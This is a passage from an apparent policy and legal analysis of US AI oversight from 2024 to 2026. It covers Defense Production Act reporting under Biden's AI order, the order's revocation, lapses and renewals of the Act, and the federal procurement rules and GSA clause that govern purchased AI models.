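The reports could still have affected companies, since preparing them might have delayed a product, and officials could have used what they learned to argue for a new law or to decide what to buy. Bullock and colleagues also considered whether the government could build a licensing system on Title I of the Defense Production Act, which allows it to direct scarce materials and services. In theory, the government could direct AI chips only to companies that met BIS's conditions. They called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law and thought it unlikely. It would also have required a separate decision under a different part of the Act.

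### Did the Defense Production Act cover these reports?

Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole. Bullock and colleagues identified section 705, the Act's Title VII power to collect information, as the likely basis because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording. BIS confirmed in its proposed rule that section 705 was the basis.

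The government's best argument was that section 705 is broad. Even after *Loper Bright*, a judge would have had to respect the "discretion" that the section expressly gives the President.

The administration still had to connect the reports to national defense. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the new models to remain competitive. BIS said it needed to know how many companies could supply such models and whether the government should encourage them to make more. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for work in which a failure could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also wanted to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such models, for example to develop weapons.

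BIS had studied AI companies before, in 1994, and it had asked other industries about security. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2018 study of suppliers for the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft that included more than ten pages on what companies paid for physical and cyber security. They see safety testing as part of making a sophisticated product, so they think questions about it belong in an industrial study, even if the answers might lead a company to produce less.

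Most opponents in Congress and the states argued from the Act's name and history that it is a law about production, and that Biden was using it to regulate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the House hearing that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head". Mace called this use of the Act illegal, cited the twenty attorneys general in support, and complained that the reporting duty had no logical end because AI would not go away. Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, defended the order's balance of innovation and safety in his opening statement but did not answer the legal objection. He quoted earlier Republican witnesses who had praised the order and said that Congress now had to act.

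Critics also commonly objected that there was no emergency. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said so in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), and Chilson argued it at length. This is a poor argument against section 705, which does not require the President to declare an emergency. Congress also wrote elsewhere in the Act that its purposes include meeting defense needs in peacetime.

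NTU doubted that AI mattered much to national defense. It argued that models were far from being able to help anyone design weapons, because a $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad was still on offer. Models reached that level in 2025, which weakened the argument. NTU's proposal for Congress has held up better. Under it, presidents could still act alone in a narrow set of defense cases but would need timely approval from Congress for new interpretations of the Act.

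The absence of any shortage was a more serious problem for the government. Chilson noted that officials mostly use section 705 to learn where to spend Title III money on expanding production. Yet AI was advancing quickly and the United States already led the field. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, added that the AI market had produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order. In her view, the government was using a power meant for tangible shortages to gather material for future regulation.

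But the government does not need to prove a shortage before it studies an industry, since one purpose of a study is to find out whether a shortage exists. Congress authorized studies of industrial "capabilities", and an industry can have plenty of capacity and still sell the Pentagon something unreliable or insecure. This is a good argument for asking about the number of developers, the security of model weights and the reliability of models that the armed forces might use. It is a weaker argument for asking about tests of whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Those results matter greatly to homeland security, which the Act counts as national defense, but they reveal little about what American industry can produce. BIS answered that the results would help it decide whether to invest in countermeasures. That is possible, but the government seems to have found this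 reason after deciding to collect the information.

Mehra accepted that section 705 is broad but argued that it covers only information that serves the "enforcement or administration" of the rest of the Act. She relied on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a presidential order issued under another broadly worded statute, on government purchasing. By her account, the court required a clear connection between such an order and the purposes of the statute, not just a claim that the policy would be beneficial.

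Some of Mehra's evidence does not fit section 4.2 well. She criticized Biden for using the Act to deal with bias, job losses and the labeling of AI-generated content, but those goals come from other parts of the order. The reports required by section 4.2 concerned training, security and a short list of dangerous capabilities. Mehra also thought a President could lawfully use Title VII to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, as a guard against foreign adversaries, if he tied the demand to specific threats and tangible defense needs. So her disagreement with Biden was partly about his reasons and how much information he demanded.

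In *Kicking the Tires*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Ball and Frazier (2026) took a narrower view of Title VII. They described it as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act and play a marginal role beside the main powers in Titles I and III. They understood its power to collect information as a way to find weak points in supply chains that could affect readiness for war, and they doubted that a President could rely on it to govern frontier models.

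Title VII's auxiliary role is a good reason not to read a licensing system into it, but it is less clearly a reason to reject reporting requirements, because section 705 permits the government to gather information. Ball and Frazier, writing about a plan to make developers submit models for government vetting before release, concluded that compelled disclosure of a model did not fit neatly into any part of the Act. Requiring a company to hand over a model for officials to test is a much larger demand than requiring it to answer questions about tests it has already run.

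The change from occasional surveys to permanent reports was probably the weakest part of the government's case. Earlier surveys had collected information about an industry at one moment, while Biden wanted reports for as long as companies trained large models. Bullock and colleagues found the main public arguments against the order "legally dubious", but they considered such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 unusual and thought it raised troubling questions about executive overreach.

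Section 705 sets no time limit, so a court could have upheld a permanent reporting duty. But BIS would have had to explain why it needed safety results every three months to administer a law about industrial supply. BIS called the system "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry", which kept the form of an industrial study, but the system would have looked more like ordinary safety supervision with each quarter. The January 2024 survey was closer to what BIS had always done and would have been easier to defend.

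Mehra also invoked the major questions doctrine. She argued that the reports could be costly and delay products, and that the nearly 700 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2024 showed the subject's political importance. She did not have an estimate of the cost. If BIS's figure of 5,000 hours was ten times too low and each hour cost $500, all the companies together would have spent $25 million a year, a tiny amount compared with the cost of the programs the Supreme Court has rejected under the doctrine. An opponent would have had to persuade judges to consider the power a President might claim next, not just the cost of these reports. Chilson raised that concern when he warned of a precedent for "unilateral Presidential regulation of the economy".

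No court ruled on any of these arguments. As of July 2024, Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit challenging the reporting duty, and the order was revoked six months later. The companies with the most obvious right to sue may have seen little reason to. Several, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and answering a confidential survey was probably cheaper than suing. A final rule with quarterly deadlines would have given them more to object to, but BIS never issued one.

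## 2025 and 2026: the order is revoked and the statute renewed for months at a time

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. It had been in force for 448 days. The revoking order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", covered 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and included no reason specific to AI.

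The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made American dominance in AI the official policy and required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. A White House fact sheet called Biden's requirements for AI companies unnecessarily burdensome.

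Trump objected to the policy but did not argue in either order that the Defense Production Act gave the government no authority to require the reports. That left the legal question open, so a later president could rely on the same reading of section 705. Trump also had his own plans for the Act, and a narrow reading might have limited them.

### What ended with the order

The revocation ended the Commerce Department's duty under section 4.2 to collect reports from AI developers. BIS's proposal for quarterly reports was not yet binding, so the new administration could drop it by taking no further action. A final rule would have been harder to undo, although Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025 and could have overturned it by joint resolution.

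The survey that BIS sent in January 2024 had a firmer legal basis, because neither section 705 nor President Obama's delegation of it depended on Biden's order. BIS could therefore send AI developers another survey without a new executive order, and a company that refused to answer would face the usual penalties.

Neither of Trump's orders dealt with the answers BIS had already collected. Section 705 still restricts their disclosure. BIS probably still has them, because federal records law generally stops an agency from simply discarding its files. The answers are much less useful now, because newer models have overtaken the ones companies were planning in early 2024.

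### What outlived it

The best-known survivor of the revocation is the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced it two days after the order, as part of NIST, the government's standards agency, to test advanced models and develop ways of measuring their risks. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. Revoking the order did not abolish the institute because the order had not created it. The institute relied on NIST's general powers, which Congress had extended in 2020 by telling the agency to work on standards and testing for AI.

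The institute did not legally depend on the order, but the Secretary of Commerce could still have closed it with a memorandum. In June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick instead renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to evaluate foreign AI systems, and to be the industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI continued the institute's testing work and took on a larger role in 2026, when it tested frontier models before release. Its agreements were voluntary, which made them easy to defend to an administration that disliked mandates.

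Other parts of Biden's program survived for similar reasons. NIST's guidance on managing AI risks was never binding, so there was little to repeal, although the administration told NIST to remove references to subjects such as misinformation and diversity. The plan to make cloud providers identify foreign customers came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021, on his last full day in office. BIS had proposed that rule in January 2024 but had not finished it. State legislation also used the threshold of 10^26 operations.

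A legal basis separate from Biden's AI order did not protect a policy the new administration wanted to end. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 under export control law, and the Commerce Department announced its rescission that May. Most of the measures that lasted were voluntary or useful to Trump's officials for their own purposes.

In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, Trump removed the layer Biden had added, the reporting duty, but did not rule out converting section 705 to use for AI safety. Congress had still not said whether the section covers that use, and section 705 was about to expire.

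### A statute with an expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on a date set in its section 717, unless Congress changes the date. The Congressional Research Service lists four provisions that do not expire: the limit on wage and price controls, the protection for companies that break other contracts to comply with the Act, the rules on voluntary agreements between companies, and the review of foreign investments. Section 705 is not among them, so if the Act lapses, BIS loses its power under that section to make companies answer its questions.

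If the Act lapses, a company that refused to answer while it was in force could probably still be punished, because a general federal law preserves penalties incurred under a temporary statute after it expires. But the confidentiality rule is part of section 705, so on a literal reading it would lapse too. Companies would then have to rely on other protections, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority.

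Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months, but the intervals have varied widely. A 2008 law extended the Act for about one year, and a 2014 law extended it for five. In 2018, Congress used the annual defense policy bill to extend it to September 30, 2025.

Congress was deadlocked over government funding on that date, and both the funding and the Act expired. The Act lapsed for about six weeks, until Congress passed a stopgap spending bill in November. If BIS's proposed rule had been in effect, AI companies would have had to submit quarterly reports by October 15, during the lapse, and BIS could not have used section 705 to enforce the deadline.

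The Congressional Research Service counts one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991, which spanned the Gulf War. In response, President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order in January 1991 that let the government put military orders first under other statutes, including the law on the draft. Those statutes gave the government a fallback for its most urgent purchases, but it does not seem to have a comparable one for a general survey of an industry.

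The November 2025 bill extended the Act only to January 30, 2026. Congress then extended it to September 30, 2026, and later to December 11. The text for the last extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), is a single sentence replacing one date with another, between provisions on food aid and on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The committee drafted it for a stopgap spending bill, which the House passed on or shortly before September 1, according to Heckman's *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* (2026). The committee's list of extensions also included a law on sharing information about cyber threats, which is now in force until December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). BIS and the Pentagon went ahead with their survey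 on 3D printing in mid-November.

The extension to December 11 lasted 72 days, which is shorter than one quarter in BIS's proposed reporting schedule. An agency can write a rule with quarterly deadlines under a statute that expires in ten weeks, because people expect Congress to renew it. But each expiry date would give a reluctant company a reason to delay.

As of December 5, 2026, Congress has not decided what to do about the December 11 deadline. If it does nothing, agencies face their third funding lapse of the year. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, considers another stopgap the most likely outcome. The White House has reportedly suggested March 31 as the new deadline, while some Democrats prefer February. On December 3, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining a stopgap with the annual defense policy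 bill and a farm bill. Thune says in Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026) that the text could come out within days, but the two parties are still negotiating over Pentagon funding and limits on military operations against Iran.

None of this has much to do with the Defense Production Act itself. The Act's expiry date is now tied to the budget, and a dispute over Iran could make it lapse even though members of Congress seem to want to keep it. They have appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion more for fiscal year 2027 alone. A permanent lapse is therefore unlikely. Congress is also unlikely to debate AI carefully in a bill it has to pass within a week.

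### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031 and change how it works. Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican from Ohio, introduced it in early 2026 with two other Republicans and two Democrats. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it on April 15 by 41 votes to none.

By August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. In June, Davidson had offered his bill as an amendment to the House's defense policy bill, so that it could become law without a separate Senate vote (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). If Congress does not pass Davidson's bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

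The most important change for AI companies may be in Title I, which lets the government have its orders filled first and allocate goods. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President could use these powers only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. At present he can use them whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote national defense.

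The limit may be narrower than that description suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the three conditions in section 101(b), which currently restricts only one use of the powers, controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Read literally, the new conditions would apply to rationing AI chips among civilian buyers but not to an order that one company accept a military contract. A court might read them more broadly, particularly if members of Congress said during debate that they meant to restrict Title I as a whole. Section 101(a) would be a better place for the conditions because it contains the main power.

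Even on the broader reading, a president could easily meet the conditions. He can declare a national emergency with a signature, and dozens are in force at any time, some decades old. The bill requires that he use the powers "to address" the emergency, so an old declaration about sanctions on a foreign government would hardly justify an order to an AI company, but a new declaration about AI would. The new declaration would at least be public, and Congress could vote to end it, though the president could veto that resolution.

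The bill would also delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so a president would have to show that an order is necessary. This change could matter more in court than the list of emergencies. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have some reason to ask whether the government could have got what it needed another way, such as by buying from a competitor. But the bill would also loosen some constraints by letting officials waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I.

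The bill would leave the power to demand information largely as it is. It would raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand tenfold, to $100,000, and the same increase would apply to officials who leak what companies tell them. Fines for violating Title I would rise similarly. The bill would also bar the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, a limit that would seldom affect a report on a training run. The Congressional Research Service notes no change to the section's central phrase, "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". If the bill passed, a government lawyer could point out that Congress had cut "appropriate" from the power to compel supply but kept it in the power to demand information.

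Only one of the changes the Congressional Research Service describes mentions AI by name. The bill would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology under the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials that reports on use of the Act. The subcommittee would decide which technologies to cover after considering AI, biotechnology, cryptography and quantum computing, materials science, semiconductors and space. It would study how these technologies affect activities essential to national defense, and how agencies and companies could use them to improve efficiency, encourage innovation and fill gaps in supply chains. The Congressional Research Service describes no duty to examine whether a model is safe to release and no power over its developer.

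The parent committee's history is a reason not to expect too much. Congress set it up in 2009 to advise the President on the whole Act and told him to appoint an executive director. No president ever did. In 2014 Congress dropped the requirement and confined the committee's annual report to Title I. The new bill would try again by giving the job to the President's budget director and authorizing $5 million a year for the post and for the manager of the Act's fund. (It is unclear whether each would get that sum or they would share it.)

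Whether the bill would confirm the use of the Act for AI depends on the use. Courts sometimes presume that Congress accepts the settled interpretation of a law when it reenacts the same words. Supporters of reporting could argue that Congress knew about the 2024 survey, kept section 705, raised its penalties and named AI as a subject for study under the Act. But their interpretation was hardly settled, because no court ever considered it and a new president abandoned it after 15 months. Opponents could argue from the same text that Congress considered AI and created a subcommittee to study it, when it could have required developers to report.

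The supporters seem to have the better argument on whether the Act allows an occasional survey of what AI companies can supply and how they protect it, because the bill would put AI more clearly within the Act's field. It would help them much less in arguing for a permanent system of safety reports. The bill would also modestly limit compelled supply, though how much would depend on how a court read section 101. A one-sentence amendment could settle any of these questions, and the committee vote may have been unanimous partly because no member proposed one.

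Other provisions would make it easier for outsiders to follow how the Act is used. Agencies would have to write annual strategies, officials would have to testify to Congress, and the committee's executive director would have to maintain a dashboard of everything agencies did under the Act. These requirements would make it harder for an agency to use the Act on an AI company without Congress noticing, which would be an improvement on 2024, when the questionnaire was not published. They would not give companies a chance to comment before receiving a demand.

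### How long orders, agencies and programs last

One revoked order and one brief lapse are too little to show whether AI rules under old statutes are unusually fragile. Political scientists have studied larger samples, mostly with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Its central measure is the hazard, the chance that something ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. If 100 orders are in force at the start of a year and presidents revoke four of them, the hazard for that year is 4 percent. At a constant 4 percent a year, half the orders would be gone after about 17 years, since 0.96^17 ≈ 0.5. Survival analysis also includes orders still in force, which an average of completed lifespans would leave out, making orders look shorter-lived than they are.

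Sharece Thrower applied this method to executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017). She estimated that the risk of revocation varied with both the circumstances in which a president signed an order and the politics of each later year. An order was more likely to be revoked when the sitting president was ideologically far from the one who had signed it.

Biden's AI order fits that finding, since the next president came from the other party and had campaigned against the order. Thrower's results suggest that an order on AI reporting would be safer under a successor with similar views, but they can't be used to calculate the odds that a particular AI order will survive. Her sample runs from the New Deal to the Obama administration and includes many routine orders that no later president had reason to change or revoke, so its overall survival rate would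 probably overstate the chances of a contested rule on a new technology.

David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 percent of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had since ceased to exist. This contradicted a common belief that government bodies almost never close, which Herbert Kaufman had encouraged in 1976 by finding that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. Kaufman's method missed any agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973, and young agencies are often the most vulnerable. Lewis's survival analysis also identified political turnover as a major cause of termination. Across his work, agencies that Congress established by statute lasted longer than those that presidents or department heads set up on their own.

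That difference matters for CAISI, which one Secretary of Commerce set up and another renamed. It has survived a change of party in the White House, the kind of event Lewis found dangerous, and a statute would make it harder for the next secretary to close. But his estimates depend on what counts as the end of an agency. CAISI stayed in NIST and kept much of its work, but it lost its old name and part of its purpose. People who valued it mainly for its safety work might say it ended in June 2025, but those who cared about access to unreleased models would disagree.

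A statute does not make a policy permanent either. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003, year by year. Programs were more likely to be eliminated or have their spending cut when the partisan makeup of the current Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that had enacted them. This suggests that, for an AI law, broad support at the start may matter as much as having a statute at all. H.R. 7688 would start well by that measure, since it has sponsors from both parties and drew no votes against it in committee.

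Unlike AI oversight, however, their programs spend money, and the people and districts that receive it will fight to keep it. A reporting duty burdens a handful of companies and benefits everyone else only slightly, so it has organized opponents and few organized defenders. The Defense Production Act has lasted partly because it resembles a spending program, with contractors, mining companies and energy companies that would object to losing it, but AI reporting had no such constituency in January 2025.

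The three studies are also hard to compare. Presidents often act by order because Congress would refuse to pass a bill, so orders include many of the policies with the strongest opposition. Some of these would have ended early in any form. The fact that executive measures did not last as long therefore does not prove that the same measures would have lasted longer as statutes, although the extra votes needed to repeal a statute make that likely.

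All three studies also concentrate on endings that leave a record, such as a revocation, a closure or a cut in funding. They would miss a reporting threshold that stays at 10^26 operations while developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computation. For six weeks in the autumn of 2025, BIS could not have used section 705 to make an AI company answer questions, yet by the usual measures the section is a great success because it has been in the Act since 1950.

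## 2024 to 2026: setting AI standards through government purchasing

The federal government can also set terms for AI developers as their customer, which does not require the Defense Production Act. It spends about $750 billion a year on contracts. If it sets the same condition for every bidder, the condition works much like a regulation for companies that want the business, because they must accept it.

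### How a contract clause comes to bind a company

The main statute is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which Congress passed to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying and managing property and services. The Act lets the President issue policies and directives that he "considers necessary" to carry it out, and presidents have used that power for aims well beyond saving money. To fight inflation, Jimmy Carter told agencies in 1978 to deny large contracts to companies that exceeded his voluntary limits on wages and prices. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the policy in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). The court required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the order and economical purchasing, and found one because contractors that held down their prices would probably charge the government less.

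But the same court rejected an order that conflicted with another statute. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the case Mehra cited against Biden's AI reports, it struck down Bill Clinton's policy of refusing contracts to companies that permanently replaced strikers, because federal labor law allowed employers to replace them.

A presidential purchasing policy reaches companies through contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the budget and supervises how agencies are run, sends agencies a binding memorandum on how to apply the policy. The agencies' contracting officers then add a clause to their contracts, which binds a company once it signs. If the company breaks the clause, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or seek to bar the company from future ones. A company that knowingly lies about something material to payment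 can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. Many clauses also require the main contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, so they can bind a developer that never dealt with the government.

### Two precedents

President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. It barred federal contractors from discriminating by race, creed, color or national origin and required them to take affirmative action to ensure equal treatment. Johnson added sex in 1967, and President Obama added sexual orientation and gender identity in 2014. Congress had already banned discrimination by employers generally in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but the duty to take affirmative action came only from the order. In 1971 a federal appeals court nevertheless upheld minority hiring goals for construction contractors in Philadelphia. It reasoned that contractors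 who excluded available workers would raise the government's costs and delay its projects.

Any president could have revoked the order by signing another one. Officials in the Reagan administration drafted a weaker version in 1985 but gave up, partly because many large companies had built their personnel systems around the rules and preferred to keep them. President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, the day after he revoked Biden's order on AI. Johnson's order had lasted 59 years, compared with 448 days for Biden's, though both were executive orders. Contractors kept their duties toward disabled workers and veterans because Congress had set those by statute in the 1970s.

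The legal limits became clearer in 2021, when Biden ordered contractors to follow COVID-19 guidance that soon required most of their employees to be vaccinated. (This was separate from the workplace safety rule that the Supreme Court blocked.) The administration argued that vaccinated employees would miss less work, which would make contracting more efficient. Several district courts blocked the mandate within three months. Three federal appeals courts largely agreed, and one said the same argument would let a president require contractors' employees to lose weight. A fourth sided with Biden, but he ended the mandate in May 2023, before the Supreme Court took up the question.

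These cases suggest that a condition is safest when it concerns the thing the government is buying. Requiring a chatbot sold to the Department of Veterans Affairs to give accurate answers easily passes that test, but requiring its developer to follow certain safety practices for all its customers would be closer to the vaccine mandate.

### The Biden memoranda and their replacements

OMB could base its AI guidance on two newer laws as well as the 1949 Act. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to take public input and then advise agencies on using AI and on reducing bias and unintended consequences. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated that instruction and required OMB to make sure that AI contracts matched the guidance. Neither law put duties on developers, but together they made the guidance easier for a new administration to rewrite than to drop.

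OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, came out in March 2024, after a draft and public comments that OMB answered. It applied to AI that affected people's safety or rights, such as a system for deciding who receives benefits. Agencies had to test these systems in realistic conditions, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. An agency that could not meet these minimum practices had to stop using the system unless it obtained a waiver or an extension. That September, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, required agencies to ensure the AI they bought met the same standards.

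Trump's OMB replaced both memoranda on April 3, 2025. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* said the new versions "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared M-24-10 with its successor, M-25-21, and found more continuity than change. The new memorandum kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officer in each agency, the public inventories of AI uses and the rule that agencies must stop using systems that fail the minimum practices. It merged the safety and rights categories into a single "high-impact" category that covers largely the same systems.

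The cuts mostly removed protections for individuals. Agencies no longer had to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or let people opt out of such decisions. The words "equity" and "bias" disappeared, and a general instruction to apply "appropriate mitigations" replaced the duty to reduce harmful bias. Friedler had worked on the Biden memorandum, so she had some reason to emphasize its survival, but the shared passages are easy to check. She and Selbst attribute the continuity partly to the two statutes and to agencies' need for instructions specific enough to follow in all their uses of AI. Agencies had reported more than two thousand uses, from spotting invasive bullfrogs to estimating veterans' risk of suicide.

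Agencies may not take a rule seriously even when it remains in force. In its inventory under Biden's memorandum, Veterans Affairs described the risks of its suicide model at length, including its worsening performance. The Justice Department listed 140 AI uses that affected safety or rights, but it wrote "None" for the key risks of every operating use it had to assess, including a gunshot detection system with well-known accuracy problems.

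OMB's April purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, affects sellers more directly. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and renewals from the same date. A vendor may not use nonpublic agency data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to test the system, and the agency should use test data that the vendor cannot see. Contracts must also make it easier to switch suppliers and must apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses. OMB encourages agencies, but does not require them, to demand that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it. The memorandum does not cover intelligence agencies, national security systems, ordinary products such as word processors with a minor AI feature,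 or AI that a contractor happens to use in its own work.

### The 2025 neutrality order

In July 2025 Trump began using the government's buying power to influence the content of AI models' answers. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models that agencies buy. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be a neutral tool that does not favor "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

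The order left it to OMB to say how agencies would recognize a neutral model. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, relies mainly on vendor documents. A vendor must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for the hidden instructions that steer the model, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with non-federal regulations, which, read literally, include those of California as well as the European Union. OMB advises agencies to avoid requiring model weights where possible.

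Most large developers already publish much of the basic material, so the minimum is not onerous. The sanction is tougher, since agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The government also has to show materiality in a False Claims Act case, which could make vendors cautious about promising neutrality at all.

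Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. But if vendors did not evaluate themselves, an official would have to decide which answers about abortion or immigration are neutral. M-26-04 encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems but does not require it. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it, so this administration will have to decide whether to keep it.

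### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the standing contracts through which much of the government buys commercial products, drafted a common AI clause rather than leaving each agency to write its own terms. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have been mandatory in GSA's contracts for AI capabilities. It also gave the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon was demanding from its suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that a second draft, in June, pulled back from that license and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government could terminate a contract for cause.

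*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA made concessions on both points in the final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final clause dropped the ban on partisan judgments and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government can still run automated tests for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend use of a model at any time. The neutrality requirement is now weaker in the clause, but M-26-04, the policy behind it, still tells agencies to address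 both principles in their contracts.

The most interesting term for AI safety requires a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less accurate. This resembles the reporting that Biden wanted under the Defense Production Act, but it covers only models in products the government buys. The term also does not mention dangerous capabilities, so a new version that was much better at cyberattacks would not trigger it if the guardrails stayed the same.

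The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, and contractors must report material violations within 72 hours. Contractors must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop or run the model for the product. Contractors' own internal use is generally exempt. The requirements about foreign origin and control need not extend to suppliers of models whose code and training data are public, but they do extend to suppliers that publish only the weights.

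GSA took two rounds of comments, more than the law required for this kind of contract term, and then issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its standard purchasing rules. It has promised formal rulemaking but has not set dates. Until then, the clause remains in effect unless GSA rescinds it, which a new administrator could do as quickly as the current one adopted it.

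### Whether the terms spread to other customers

Supporters of regulation through purchasing often expect the government's terms to spread to the rest of the market. Training a separate frontier model for one customer would be very expensive, so a developer might build all its models to meet its strictest large buyer's standard. Baker Botts' *OMB Issues New Guidance on Acquisition of AI in the Federal Government* predicted that M-24-18 would "influence industry standards". OMB rescinded the memorandum just over six months after issuing it, which left little time for that to happen. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises private companies to copy the part of GSA's clause that combines notice of a model change with a chance to test the new model. Zava is one blogger, however, and most private buyers lack GSA's bargaining power.

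Another weakness in the argument is that developers can easily adapt a finished model. They can give government users different instructions, filters and data storage without retraining it, so contract terms covering these features are unlikely to spread to other customers. Documents are more likely to spread, because a developer that has written a safety summary for one customer can give it to all of them at no extra cost.

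The older contractor rules offer some evidence that the effects of purchasing terms can outlast a contract. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller studied workplaces that became federal contractors and so came under Executive Order 11246. After five years, the Black share of their employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and it kept growing at a similar pace after they stopped being contractors. Miller attributes this partly to better methods of screening applicants. A developer that builds a good testing program for a federal contract might likewise keep it after the contract ends. But Miller's result concerns companies that had once accepted the terms, and it does not show that their competitors made similar changes.

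If the terms did spread, they would be harder to defend in court. The government may choose what it buys, but the Supreme Court held in 2013 that it could not use funding conditions to control what recipients said outside the funded program. A neutrality rule that in practice determined how a chatbot answered everyone would be open to the same objection.

Purchasing terms also bind only companies that choose to sell to the government, and they do not cover models that a company keeps for its own research. A supplier can in principle reject the terms, though the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company refused its terms. A company with many private customers may lose less money by giving up federal sales than by complying, so the terms could fail to reach the developers that most need oversight.

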